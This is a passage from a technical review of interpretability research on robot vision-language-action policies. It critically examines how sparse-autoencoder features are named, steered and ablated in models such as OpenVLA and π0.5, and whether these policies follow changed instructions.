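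A feature matched to a concept may instead track the scene, as can happen with probes. INTERACT applies to only one task, so a feature for anything unique to that task, such as its furniture, would perfectly separate INTERACT examples from the rest. Grant and colleagues note that an object and its location during training vary together in every learned feature, so a BOWL feature could represent the place where the bowl usually stands.

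Grant and colleagues identify the tasks only by number and assign the OPEN feature to tasks 0 and 1. In the order used by LIBERO's own code, both tasks involve putting two groceries in a basket in the same living-room scene, and none of the ten instructions contains the word "open". The paper may number the tasks differently, but if it uses this order, the OPEN feature probably represents the scene or the basket.

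A permutation test would show whether a perfect score is unusual. Researchers would assign the OPEN label to each of the other 44 pairs of tasks and search all the features again each time. If most pairs also had a perfect feature, the original result would not be evidence of a feature for opening. Even if no other pair did, the p-value could not fall below 1/45, or 0.022. For INTERACT the minimum is 1/10, so no INTERACT result on these ten tasks could be significant at the usual 5% level. The test would have to reassign labels by whole task. Shuffling labels among single episodes would give near-identical episodes different labels, which almost no feature could separate, so the real labels would look good by comparison.

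Testing on held-out tasks would address the scene problem more directly. Researchers could choose the OPEN feature and its threshold using one OPEN task and some of the other tasks, then test it on the remaining tasks, ideally in a different scene. INTERACT would need a second task before it could be tested this way. Grant and colleagues report neither kind of test for these results. They do say that removing features from the running policy showed that some represent general movements without a clear meaning.

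It may not be possible to test a named feature in a very different environment with the same SAE. Grant and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 0 of X-VLA using LIBERO, where it reconstructs activations with an R² of 0.99. On activations from a simulated WidowX arm, R² falls to 0.34, and by the middle layers it is zero or below. If a feature named "bowl" doesn't respond to a bowl in the new environment, the cause may be poor reconstruction by the SAE rather than an incorrect name.

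### Finding events in the arm's motion

Jin and colleagues looked for recurring moments within a task instead of comparing whole tasks. They ran OpenVLA and π0.5 on all 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 rollouts per task, and trained SAEs on individual tokens. They found the moments using only the path of the end-effector, the part of the arm that holds the gripper.

Automatic Waypoint Extraction chooses the fewest points for which straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the gripper's real path. If the gripper moves 30 cm across the table, descends 20 cm to a cup and rises again, the algorithm keeps the start, the corner above the cup, the lowest point and the end as keyframes. In LIBERO, this gives about four or five keyframes per rollout in the three shorter suites and six or seven in LIBERO-10.

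Position alone can't show which keyframes belong together, because a grasp and a release may happen close to each other. Jin and colleagues therefore describe each keyframe by three things:

- the average SigLIP embedding of five camera frames around it, with a weight of 1.0
- the end-effector's position and the gripper's state, with a weight of 0.5
- progress through the rollout, with a weight of 0.4

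The method groups similar keyframes within each task and counts a group as an event if it occurs in at least half of the rollouts.

| Suite | OpenVLA: groups found | OpenVLA: events kept | π0.5: groups found | π0.5: events kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 48 | 36 | 46 | 36 |
| Object | 58 | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Goal | 50 | 37 | 44 | 35 |
| LIBERO-10 | 74 | 61 | 63 | 56 |

That is just over four events per task for both policies. However, Jin and colleagues tuned the weights to bring the number of events close to the number of keyframes in a rollout, so the match between the two numbers is not independent evidence that the groups are right.

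For OpenVLA, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, also received example images from each event and returned a short description and one of six phases, such as "contact" or "detach". These labels describe the events, and the feature ranking does not use them.

### Linking a feature to an event

For each keyframe, Jin and colleagues take a feature's average activation at each of 11 time steps, from five before the keyframe to five after it. They compare this sequence with three templates: a pulse at the keyframe, a step up and a step down. Before the comparison, they subtract the mean from each template and scale the template to length 1.

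With a window of only three steps, the pulse template would be (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and the step-up template would be (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). The score is the sum of each template value times the activation at the same step, with negative sums set to zero.

| Activation over three steps | Pulse score | Step-up score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |

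The third feature is the most active but scores zero because its activity doesn't change. Jin and colleagues average the scores over a rollout's keyframes for the event, keep the best template, and then average over rollouts. To rank features for a whole suite, they average over all its events.

Rankings based on average activation near events and average activation throughout the task share 94–100% of their top features, so features that are very active near events are usually very active throughout the task. In OpenVLA's last layer, the event-aligned ranking shares only 5% of its top features with either of these rankings.

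Unlike Cohen's d, the event-aligned score depends on a feature's scale, so doubling the activation doubles the score. Random fluctuations also raise it, because negative results become zero instead of cancelling positive ones. A feature that fluctuates independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 2 would score about 0.8 on average on any one template, even when no event occurs. Scoring the same features at random times would show how much of a high score comes from the event, but Jin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

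In π0.5, a feature that matches an event may reflect a plan rather than something the robot has sensed. Jin and colleagues assign each action token to the time step it will control, so an activation they count at a grasp may come from a forward pass several steps earlier.

### Do the event matches hold up?

Jin and colleagues removed OpenVLA's top five event-aligned features, one at a time, to test whether the ranking finds features that affect success. The success rate, initially 68%, fell by an average of 19.2 percentage points. It fell by 4.2 points when they removed features chosen by average activation near events, and rose by 0.7 points when they removed random features. The ranking therefore identifies influential features in OpenVLA, but the test doesn't confirm that each feature represents the event it matches.

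Many of the features matched to events don't seem specific to one task. Jin and colleagues took the top feature for each of 30 events in LIBERO-10 and removed it during the task that contained the event, then during a different task. Success fell by 17.8 points in the first case and 17.3 in the second. They suggest that many of these features are involved in movements the tasks share, such as reaching or grasping. Their score charts also show a few features with high scores on many events, in both OpenVLA and π0.5's backbone. A name like "releases the cream cheese" is too narrow for a feature that is active at every release.

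The ranking is fairly stable when the rollouts change. Jin and colleagues resampled the LIBERO-Spatial rollouts 1,000 times, and OpenVLA's top five typically contained the same five features. For π0.5's action expert, two of the original top three typically remained. Retraining the SAE has a larger effect. When SAEs were trained from different random starting points, at most two of the top five features matched, although the rankings of matched features correlated at about 0.9. Researchers who retrain an SAE therefore have to match and name its features again.

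### What each method can miss

The contrastive and event-aligned scores suit different kinds of features. A feature that stays at 5 whenever a bowl is present and at zero otherwise would have a very high Cohen's d for BOWL but an event-aligned score of zero. A feature that pulses at every grasp would have a high event-aligned score, but its Cohen's d would be close to zero if both groups of tasks involve grasping.

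| | Contrastive score | Event-aligned score |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers must supply | concept names and the tasks that contain them | end-effector paths, images and clustering settings |
| What the data must contain | tasks with and without the concept | repeated rollouts of the same task |
| Features it can miss | phases that occur in every task | objects or conditions that stay constant |
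| Other explanations for a high score | scene, layout or task identity | other changes at the same moment, or random fluctuation |

The two methods could also check each other. If a supposed OPEN feature has a high contrastive score and switches on when the gripper pulls a drawer, recognising the kitchen cannot fully explain its activity. Researchers would still have to move the drawer to tell whether the feature responds to the drawer or its location. Alternatively, they could compare closely matched inputs, as Khan and colleagues (2025) did when they derived steering directions from pairs that differ in the target action.

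Both methods can miss an event that doesn't change the arm's path. If a cup slips out of the gripper and the arm carries on as before, Automatic Waypoint Extraction finds no extra keyframe. The contrastive score doesn't identify the slip either, because a slip can happen in any task and doesn't change the task label. Jin and colleagues propose that future work use object motion, contact and force to find such events.

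## Does changing a sparse feature change what the robot does?

A feature that is active during every grasp may help produce the grasp or only accompany it. To find out which, researchers change the feature while the policy runs and compare the robot's behaviour with and without the change.

### Adding, rescaling and removing a feature

Each SAE feature has a direction d in activation space and a strength z on the current input. There are two basic ways to change what it contributes to the activation h:

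adding: h′ = h + c·d

rescaling: h′ = h + (α − 1)·z·d

Adding shifts the activation by a fixed amount c, whatever the feature's current strength. Rescaling multiplies that strength by α, so α = 2 doubles it, α = 1 leaves it unchanged, and α = 0 removes the feature (ablation).

In the worked example from the first section, an SAE with four features encodes the activation (2, 4) and keeps only the strongest feature, which has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 4.4. Another feature, with direction (−0.8, 0.6), scores 0.8, but TopK sets its strength to zero. The table gives the activation after each operation.

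| Operation | On the active feature | On the inactive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction with c = 2 | (3.2, 5.6) | (0.4, 5.2) |
| Rescale with α = 1.5 | (3.32, 5.76) | (2, 4) |
| Set to zero | (−0.64, 0.48) | (2, 4) |

Rescaling an inactive feature has no effect because any multiple of zero is zero. Rescaling can therefore test whether the strength of an existing signal matters, but only adding a feature can test whether it can start a behaviour. Adding can, though, create a combination of features that the policy never produces by itself.

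Both formulas start from the original activation, so they keep whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A cruder method replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, which mixes the effect of the edit with the reconstruction error. Jin and colleagues found that replacing activations in OpenVLA's last layer with unedited reconstructions cut success from 68% to 35%, even though the reconstructions accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the activations. With the same replacement in π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

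### Speed and height through single neurons

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robot policies without an SAE. They worked with single neurons in the feed-forward layers, where each neuron contributes a fixed vector to the layer's output:

feed-forward output = Σ fᵢ·wᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activity of neuron i on the current input and wᵢ is its vector. Häon and colleagues listed the vocabulary words closest to each vector, chose neurons whose lists contained words such as "slow", and set those neurons' activity to a fixed number. This works even if a neuron would otherwise be inactive, and it requires no new training data.

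A simulation experiment tested groups of 10 or 20 "fast" or "slow" neurons in OpenVLA at several strengths, with ten rollouts for each LIBERO-10 task. The end-effector moved 28% further on average with the fast neurons than with the slow ones. The paper reports that every comparison was significant, but effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so the fast neurons apparently produced slightly less movement in at least one setting. With 100 rollouts per setting, an effect of 0.09 would rarely be significant, so the analysis may have counted time steps as independent samples. Comparing fast with slow neurons also doesn't show how either group differs from random neurons.

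"Up" neurons in the second half of the network had a much larger effect than those in the first half, with average displacements of 0.086 and 0.007. But Häon and colleagues measured displacement along the y axis, and LIBERO's vertical axis is z, so unless they renamed the axes, the measured movement was sideways.

The robot experiments had better controls. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST for a UR5 arm on two tasks. In the demonstrations, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at three different heights and a toy seal to a plate at three different speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. They then set six neurons at a time to a value of 10 and collected ten rollouts per condition.

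Changing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and changing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements per step. Changing the "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest this may be because the policy already treats its default movement as high and fast. Changing six random neurons made almost no difference, so the "low" and "slow" results are unlikely to be a side effect of disturbing the network. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction was less effective than changing the neurons.

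However, they used only one random set of six neurons. In the speed test, they computed the steered actions at each step but executed only the unmodified policy's actions. Every condition therefore received the same images, which makes the comparison fair, but the test doesn't show whether a slowed robot would still finish the task.

Later tests of the method gave mixed results. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, it failed to direct a robot towards chips of a chosen colour. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' experiments, it helped a robot choose a bowl but made it less likely to grasp a bottle by its base.

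### A direction from pairs of inputs

Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, used an SAE to make a robot open its gripper. Their policy follows the design of Magma, a multimodal model that combines an image encoder with the language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They took an existing SAE for layer 25 of the language model, instead of training one on robot data, and inserted it at the same layer of the policy.

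They collected pairs of inputs that were as similar as possible, except that the target action was to open the gripper in one and close it in the other. For each pair, they subtracted the feature strengths for "close" from those for "open", then averaged the differences across pairs. For example, if three features have strengths of (5, 0, 2) for "open" and (1, 0, 2) for "close" in one pair, the difference is (4, 0, 0). If a second pair has strengths of (3, 1, 4) and (1, 0, 4), its difference is (2, 1, 0), and the average is (3, 0.5, 0). The third feature cancels out because it is equally strong in both inputs of each pair.

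During a rollout, they added a multiple of this average to the feature strengths, decoded the result and replaced the activation with it. The addition can switch on inactive features because it happens after the encoder has chosen which ones to keep.

In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, steering kept the gripper open longer. Feature 4909 had a dominant role, but steering it also changed the activity of many other features, so Khan and colleagues conclude that the features are not cleanly separated.

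The study covers one task and one behaviour. It reports no success rate, which is a serious gap because the robot has to close its gripper to lift the carrot. It also includes no comparison with a random direction. Since the SAE comes from a text model, its reconstruction error on robot inputs could affect the gripper even without steering. Repeating the rollouts with the reconstruction alone would measure this effect.

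### Steering with general features

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on the robot policy itself and steered it by adding a scaled feature direction to the activation. They report that steering general features on LIBERO produced behaviour that matched the features' meaning, and that the same features could be used across tasks and scenes. Only the small minority of features that their classifier counted as general are candidates for this kind of steering.

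Steering can show that a feature affects what the robot does without showing what the feature represents. F1902, for example, is active while the arm carries an object. If π0.5 uses it as a signal that the gripper is holding something, adding it before the grasp should send the arm to the destination empty-handed, which should not happen if F1902 only correlates with carrying. But the arm could also skip the grasp if F1902 represented elapsed time and the policy used time to decide which movement comes next.

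According to Grant and colleagues, Swann's group has also used SAE features to steer which object π0.5 chooses on a real DROID robot when the instruction is empty. This is evidence that a feature can supply a missing target. Overriding an explicit instruction would be a harder test, because the instruction would also influence the choice.

### Removing one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues tested removal more systematically. They set one feature at a time to zero throughout the rollout and ran five rollouts per task for each feature. They compared four ways of choosing features: changes in activity at events such as a grasp (event-aligned), average activity near events, average activity over whole rollouts (task-mean), and random choice among features that are active at least occasionally. The table gives the average success rate for three of these methods. The fourth, average activity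 near events, gave results similar to task-mean.

| Where | Unmodified | Event-aligned | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 0 | 96.8% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 16 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
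| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the top three event-aligned features account for almost all of the drop from 68.0% to 48.8%. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any top-ranked feature stops the robot from completing its task, so how the features are ranked hardly matters. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity rather than evidence of features for particular events.

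Changing random features in the expert can also make the robot fail. In layer 5, changing each of the three sets of random features lowered the success rate by 21 to 25 percentage points on average across four LIBERO suites, each with its own SAE. If one feature caused complete failure in one suite and the features for the other three suites had no effect, the average loss would be about 24 points. The averages may therefore reflect a few features that cause complete failure among many that have little effect.

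Removing one feature from the backbone does almost nothing. Jin and colleagues then removed 16 random active features at once, with these results:

| Suite | Unmodified | 16 features removed, layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98% | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| Object | 99% | 53% | 89% | 100% |
| Goal | 98% | 8% | 79% | 96% |
| LIBERO-10 | 93% | 77% | 84% | 95% |

Removing 16 features together at layer 0 causes an average loss of about 46 points. Removing one random feature there causes an average loss of 0.7 points, so 16 such losses would add up to only about 11. The features may be redundant, so that the policy still works until several are missing. Alternatively, the larger edit may push the activation too far from its normal range.

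A simpler explanation for the lack of any effect at layer 16 is that the edit could reach the action expert through only one more layer. The expert reads from the backbone at every layer, but an edit to a layer's output can only change what the expert reads from later layers. Swann and colleagues also trained an SAE on layer 17, the last backbone layer, whose output π0.5 discards. If they recorded that output, the SAE's features could describe the scene but could not influence the movement during that forward pass.

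### How much of the damage comes from the size of the edit?

Removing a feature moves the activation in proportion to the feature's strength, so if two directions have the same length, removing a feature of strength 10 moves the activation 20 times as far as removing one of strength 0.5. All three of Jin and colleagues' rankings by score favour strong features, so removing a random active feature can be too weak a control.

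In a separate test, they scaled the top event-aligned feature to α = 0.6 and measured how far this moved the activation at each step. They then moved the activation by the same distance in directions that did not come from an SAE. Each success rate in the table comes from 200 rollouts.

| Direction | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π0.5 expert, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 72.0% | 99.0% |
| Event-aligned SAE feature | 72.5% | 77.0% |
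| Principal component | 73.0% | 79.5% |
| Single entry of the activation | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| Random direction | 70.5% | 89.0% |
| Difference between averages at events and at other times | 72.5% | 90.5% |

In π0.5, pushing along the SAE feature lowered performance by 22 points and pushing along the random direction lowered it by 10, so almost half of the drop could come from the size of the push alone. Pushing along a principal component lowered performance nearly as much as the SAE feature did, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Jin and colleagues picked the highest-ranked of 64 random directions, so the one they used is not entirely random.

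None of the edits, including the one to the SAE feature, had a measurable effect in OpenVLA, so the test doesn't explain the 19-point loss from removing event-aligned features completely. Explaining it would require edits of matching size at α = 0.

Researchers can also test a feature by weakening it during a task that doesn't contain its event. When Jin and colleagues reduced event-aligned features in π0.5's expert to 70% of their strength, success fell by 24 points on the tasks used to select them and by 27 points on other tasks. The features evidently support movements that many tasks share, as in OpenVLA.

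Removing top features harms π0.5's performance across different SAEs and starting positions. On new starting positions in LIBERO-Goal, removing the top features of three separately trained SAEs reduced success by 67 to 89 percentage points. For two features of the original SAE, success was again 0%.

Jin and colleagues also varied the time at which they removed a feature. They used 12 tasks and only starting positions from which the unmodified π0.5 succeeds. In the table, "the end" is when the unmodified policy completed the task.

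| What they removed | When | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Event-aligned feature | last 10 steps before the end | 83.9% |
| Event-aligned feature | last 30 steps before the end | 71.1% |
| Event-aligned feature | an earlier period of 30 steps | 58.3% |
| Event-aligned feature | whole rollout | 16.7% |
| Random feature | last 30 steps before the end | 91.7% |

Removing a feature throughout the rollout gave 0% success on ten tasks and 100% on the other two, so the effect of this type of edit depends on the task. Comparing the earlier and later periods doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because Jin and colleagues chose the earlier period to maximise the feature's activity, which also made the edit larger.

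### What do no effect and total failure mean?

Suppose a later layer closes the gripper whenever the strengths of two features add up to at least 3, and each feature normally has a strength of 4. Removing either one leaves a total of 4, so the gripper still closes. Removing both leaves 0, so the gripper stays open. A researcher who removed only one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

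Redundancy is only one possible reason for a lack of effect, and total failure is just as ambiguous:

| Result | Possible explanation | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Other features carry the same information | Remove the related features together |
| No effect | The feature's name is wrong, or it was inactive during the test | Check its activity and measure the specific movement that the name implies |
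| No effect | Later computation doesn't read the edited activation | Replace the whole activation at the same place |
| Failure | The edit was too large | Push the activation equally far in random directions |
| Failure | The feature supports movements common to many tasks | Remove it in tasks without the named concept |

Random features are most useful as controls when they match the tested feature in typical strength and in how often they are active. Several random draws are better than one, because a single draw from π0.5's expert may happen to make the robot fail its task. If the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, researchers also need rollouts with the unedited reconstruction.

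The policy's general tolerance for damage matters too. Grant and colleagues set whole layers to zero. X-VLA's success fell to 0% in every suite whichever layer they chose, and GR00T's action transformer failed in the same way. SmolVLA was much more robust when they zeroed one layer of its expert:

| | Goal | Object | Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, unmodified | 74.8% | 87.6% | 65.6% | 41.2% |
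| One expert layer set to zero, average over layers | 71.0% | 76.5% | 61.8% | 19.2% |

If a policy can work without an entire layer, its success without one feature from that layer is weak evidence of what the feature represents. In X-VLA, failure would be less informative than success. Part of this difference between models may come from the method, since Grant and colleagues intervene on the feed-forward output in SmolVLA. Zeroing that output leaves the contributions of earlier layers in the residual stream, whereas zeroing the residual stream itself erases them.

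### Changing a movement without breaking the task

When an edit changes one aspect of a movement and the robot still succeeds, general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the change. Jin and colleagues rescaled features in layer 5 of π0.5's action expert and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. They tested three top-ranked and three random features on each of two tasks. At α = 1.5, rescaling one feature per task made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in the other, and every rollout succeeded.

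The feature that added 6.1 cm was one of the random ones, so the event-aligned ranking was not necessary for finding it. Both were also the best of six candidates, which tends to exaggerate the size of an effect. In a follow-up with other SAEs, Jin and colleagues tested one top-ranked feature on 30 starting positions they had not used before:

| Scale α | Change in the bowl's maximum height | Successful rollouts |
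|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (unmodified) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

The effect was real but small. At α = 1.5, amplifying the chosen feature raised the bowl 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature did, and doubling the chosen feature raised it no further. In a similar test with a milk carton, amplifying the chosen feature raised the carton higher than the unmodified policy did, but amplifying a random feature worked at least as well.

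Jin and colleagues also tested the bowl feature with an unrelated instruction that didn't involve handling objects. The unmodified policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts. Amplifying the feature did not increase the lift, so the feature can adjust a movement already under way but apparently can't start one.

Success rates also miss edits that change the arm's path but not the task's outcome. In OpenVLA, when the task succeeded both with and without the edit, removing event-aligned features shifted the arm's path by an average of 4.5 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for random features.

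When Jin and colleagues reduced selected features in the last layer of π0.5's expert on a real arm, the gripper ended up further from the coloured chips named in the instruction, but this did not reliably control which colour the arm approached. They limited the feature scale α on the robot for safety, because in simulation the policy went from normal success to complete failure over a narrow range of α.

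### Redirecting the arm to another object

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* tests a more specific prediction, that an edit can make MolmoAct2 reach for a different object from the one it was told to pick up. Each scene has two objects at opposite ends of a table, and the edit leaves the image and the instruction unchanged.

The researchers first replaced complete activations with those from the condition in which the other object was the target. This redirected the predicted movement at three places in the network:

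- In layer 3, the word for the object determines what the robot looks for.
- In layer 7, 63 image positions determine where it perceives each object.
- In layer 23, a position from which the policy reads out the action determines where the arm should go.

They then searched for a small set of features that recovers at least 75% of this effect. If s is the shift in the predicted endpoint from editing features and p is the shift from replacing the whole activation, then

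recovery = 100 × (s·p) / (p·p)

If full replacement moves the endpoint by (20, 0) cm and the feature edit moves it by (15, 5) cm, recovery is 100 × 300/400 = 75%. The 5 cm of sideways movement doesn't affect recovery.

The table gives the average number of features and the recovery on held-out inputs for 52 combinations of scene and instruction. A block is a feature made of three numbers, while an ordinary SAE feature is a single number.

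| Place | Blocks needed | Recovery with blocks | SAE features needed | Recovery with SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object word, layer 3 | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Image positions, layer 7 | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| Action readout, layer 23 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98% |

The first two edits need fewer blocks than SAE features, but those blocks contain more numbers in total. At layer 7, the 20.4 blocks contain about 61 numbers, compared with 36 for the SAE, which also transfers better to held-out inputs.

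These results concern only the first predicted action chunk. For complete rollouts, the researchers asked the robot to put an object in a basket and edited the object word throughout each attempt. They tested three pairs of objects in both directions, with 60 attempts for each method.

| | Approached the other object | Grasped it | Put it in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 2.3 per edit on average | 100% | 97% | 93% |
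| SAE features, 2.5 per edit on average | 88% | 83% | 75% |

General damage to the model can't explain why the robot picks up a specific different object and puts it in a basket. The positions of the objects and the basket also changed between attempts, so the features can't just represent a fixed location. This addresses Grant and colleagues' concern about feature steering, that an object and its training location vary together.

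The edit has limited practical use because it replaces part of one word's representation with part of another's, and a user could get the same result by changing the word in the instruction. Still, the experiment shows that two or three features can carry most of the information that determines the target. The edits at layers 7 and 23 have not been tested in the same way in complete rollouts. For the image positions, the method would have to track the objects as they move through the picture.

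### Removing a behaviour through the training data

The same study's masking experiment with F1515, the feature for recovery from a failed grasp, retrained π0.5 to change its weights instead of editing its activations. The retrained policy was much slower to reopen an empty gripper. The researchers changed nothing while the policy ran, so no edit pushed an activation out of its normal range.

Each control selected 150,656 frames, the same number as F1515, and the random control used periods of the same lengths. The selection made with a single direction fitted to labelled recoveries overlapped most with F1515's. Both methods chose 20% of the frames that either chose, yet masking the direction's selection delayed reopening far less than masking F1515's. All the policies shared the same random seed and order of training data, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much the times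 would vary with another seed.

The experiment does not show whether the policy uses F1515 itself when it reopens the gripper. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the feature in the original policy during a failed grasp and compare any delay in reopening with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction.

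## Does the policy act on the instruction it encodes?

Editing the word for an object can redirect MolmoAct2, so at least one policy uses its instruction to choose a target. Other policies often continue with a familiar task when the instruction itself changes, even though the change is easy to detect in their activations. Grant and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the type of prompt a policy had received, such as a correct instruction, an empty string or a prompt with the wrong object name. They report accuracy above 99% in the late layers of every VLA they tested, but their table of probe scores gives this result only for π0.5's backbone (99.3%).

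The high accuracy is unsurprising because, as with the task probes, the prompt is part of the input. It is more puzzling that the robot's behaviour often changes so little.

### Empty and altered prompts

Grant and colleagues gave each policy an empty prompt and counted how often the robot still completed the original task. Each cell shows success with the correct instruction, then with the empty prompt.

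| Policy | Object | Spatial | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | – | 97% → 0% | 83% → 67% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% | 88% → 28% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | – | – | – |

Success falls furthest in the Goal suite for every policy tested on it. The suite's ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In the Object suite, the objects on the table differ between tasks, so they can also identify the task. Grant and colleagues conclude that language matters only when the scene is ambiguous.

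SmolVLA doesn't fit this rule, since it failed all 500 Object rollouts with an empty prompt. But another SmolVLA checkpoint, fine-tuned for the simulated benchmark MetaWorld, still succeeded 82% of the time on easy tasks, compared with 85% with the correct instruction. The two checkpoints share an architecture, so the effect of removing the instruction seems to depend on fine-tuning as well as the scene.

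Training data can make the instruction almost unnecessary. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained on camera images alone that succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts across 24 RoboCasa tasks. The same kind of policy trained with instructions reached 47.8%.

A policy given an empty prompt may fail because that input is unusual rather than because the policy lacks information. *Encoded but Not in Control* replaced instructions with random sentences, and π0.5 still completed 64.9% of the original Object tasks. When only the object nouns changed, success was 96.6%, close to the normal 98.2%.

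That last result probably understates how much the nouns matter. The published list of words to replace includes "basket" and "butter" but not "ketchup", "milk" or "soup". If the code follows the list, it replaces only "basket" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", so the instruction still names the target.

Negation is another weak test, because the prompt still names the task and robot demonstrations rarely teach a policy how to respond to a prohibition. In Grant and colleagues' study, when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts (96.7%).

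### A new target in the same scene

A better test is to give the robot a different instruction that it could carry out. The matched scenes in *Encoded but Not in Control* allow this because every alternative target is visible and within reach. The paper tests π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. In the table, "approached" means the arm committed to reaching for the object.

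| Policy | Setting | Approached requested object | Completed requested task | Approached original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5 | real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
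| GR00T N1.7 | real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Under an ordinary success test, these policies would look excellent, because the original instruction and the familiar behaviour agree.

The researchers then fitted probes to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning. They used the ten simulated scenes and six real ones, each with six possible targets. They averaged the activations over the instruction's tokens for each combination of scene and target, then trained one ridge-regression probe to identify the requested object and another to identify the scene. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate on held-out combinations, before and after fine-tuning.

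Fine-tuning therefore did not erase the name of the requested object. But the name is part of the input here too, so the probes could be detecting the word "ketchup" even if the model does not link it to the ketchup in the image. The paper reports no comparison with probes on the input word embeddings, which would probably score just as well.

The researchers applied each policy's own output layers to intermediate activations to test whether the new instruction affects the movement at all. Random sentences generally changed the predicted actions most, followed by the names of other visible objects and then by nouns for things outside the scene. The instruction clearly affects the computation, but the comparison uses only one successful rollout per policy, and the change in predicted actions may not be towards the requested object.

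They also estimated how much each type of token contributes to the action expert through attention. Instruction tokens supplied 26–28% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. They consider these shares small, but a contribution of a quarter could easily determine which of two objects the policy chooses if the other contributions were the same for both.

Fine-tuning did change how the instruction activations are organised. The researchers split them into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain:

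unique to scene = R² from scene and target together − R² from target alone

If scene and target together explain 75% of a component's variation and the target alone explains 20%, the scene's unique share is 55 percentage points. The target's unique share is calculated the same way, by subtracting what the scene alone explains. After fine-tuning π0.5 on LIBERO, the scene's unique share rose and the target's fell in all 12 components at every analysed layer from layer 2 onward. A probe can still find the target in these activations because it needs only a direction that separates the target names, even if that direction accounts for little of the variation.

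The paper does not claim that this shift causes the failures, and it tests no remedy. It recommends training and evaluating policies in scenes where several actions are valid and the instruction determines which one to take.

### Two routes from the words to the arm

A robot arm that doesn't reach for the requested object may be following the scene's usual task or heading for where the requested object stood during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished these possibilities by recording where the gripper first closed. When they requested a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the scene's usual target. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the requested object's training position, even though the object was now elsewhere.

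So the instruction changed π0.5's destination, which seems to conflict with the 86.5% of rollouts in which π0.5 kept to the original object. The different measures may explain part of this. *Encoded but Not in Control* records which object the arm approaches. A policy that has memorised where the requested object stood in training would go to that position, and if the original object is now there, the policy would appear to ignore the instruction.

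Grant and colleagues also concluded that π0.5 doesn't use the object's name to decide where to go, because changing the name had no significant effect on the arm's final position. This is weak evidence on LIBERO-Object, where every task ends at the basket, so the arm would finish in about the same place whichever object it picked up.

Zhang and colleagues next swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. In π0.5, attention from the requested object's name followed it to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old position. They then ran 200 rollouts in which they blocked, one at a time, two attention routes from the instruction to the action tokens, one direct and one through the image tokens.

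| Blocked connection | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Image tokens to instruction | 0 of 200 |
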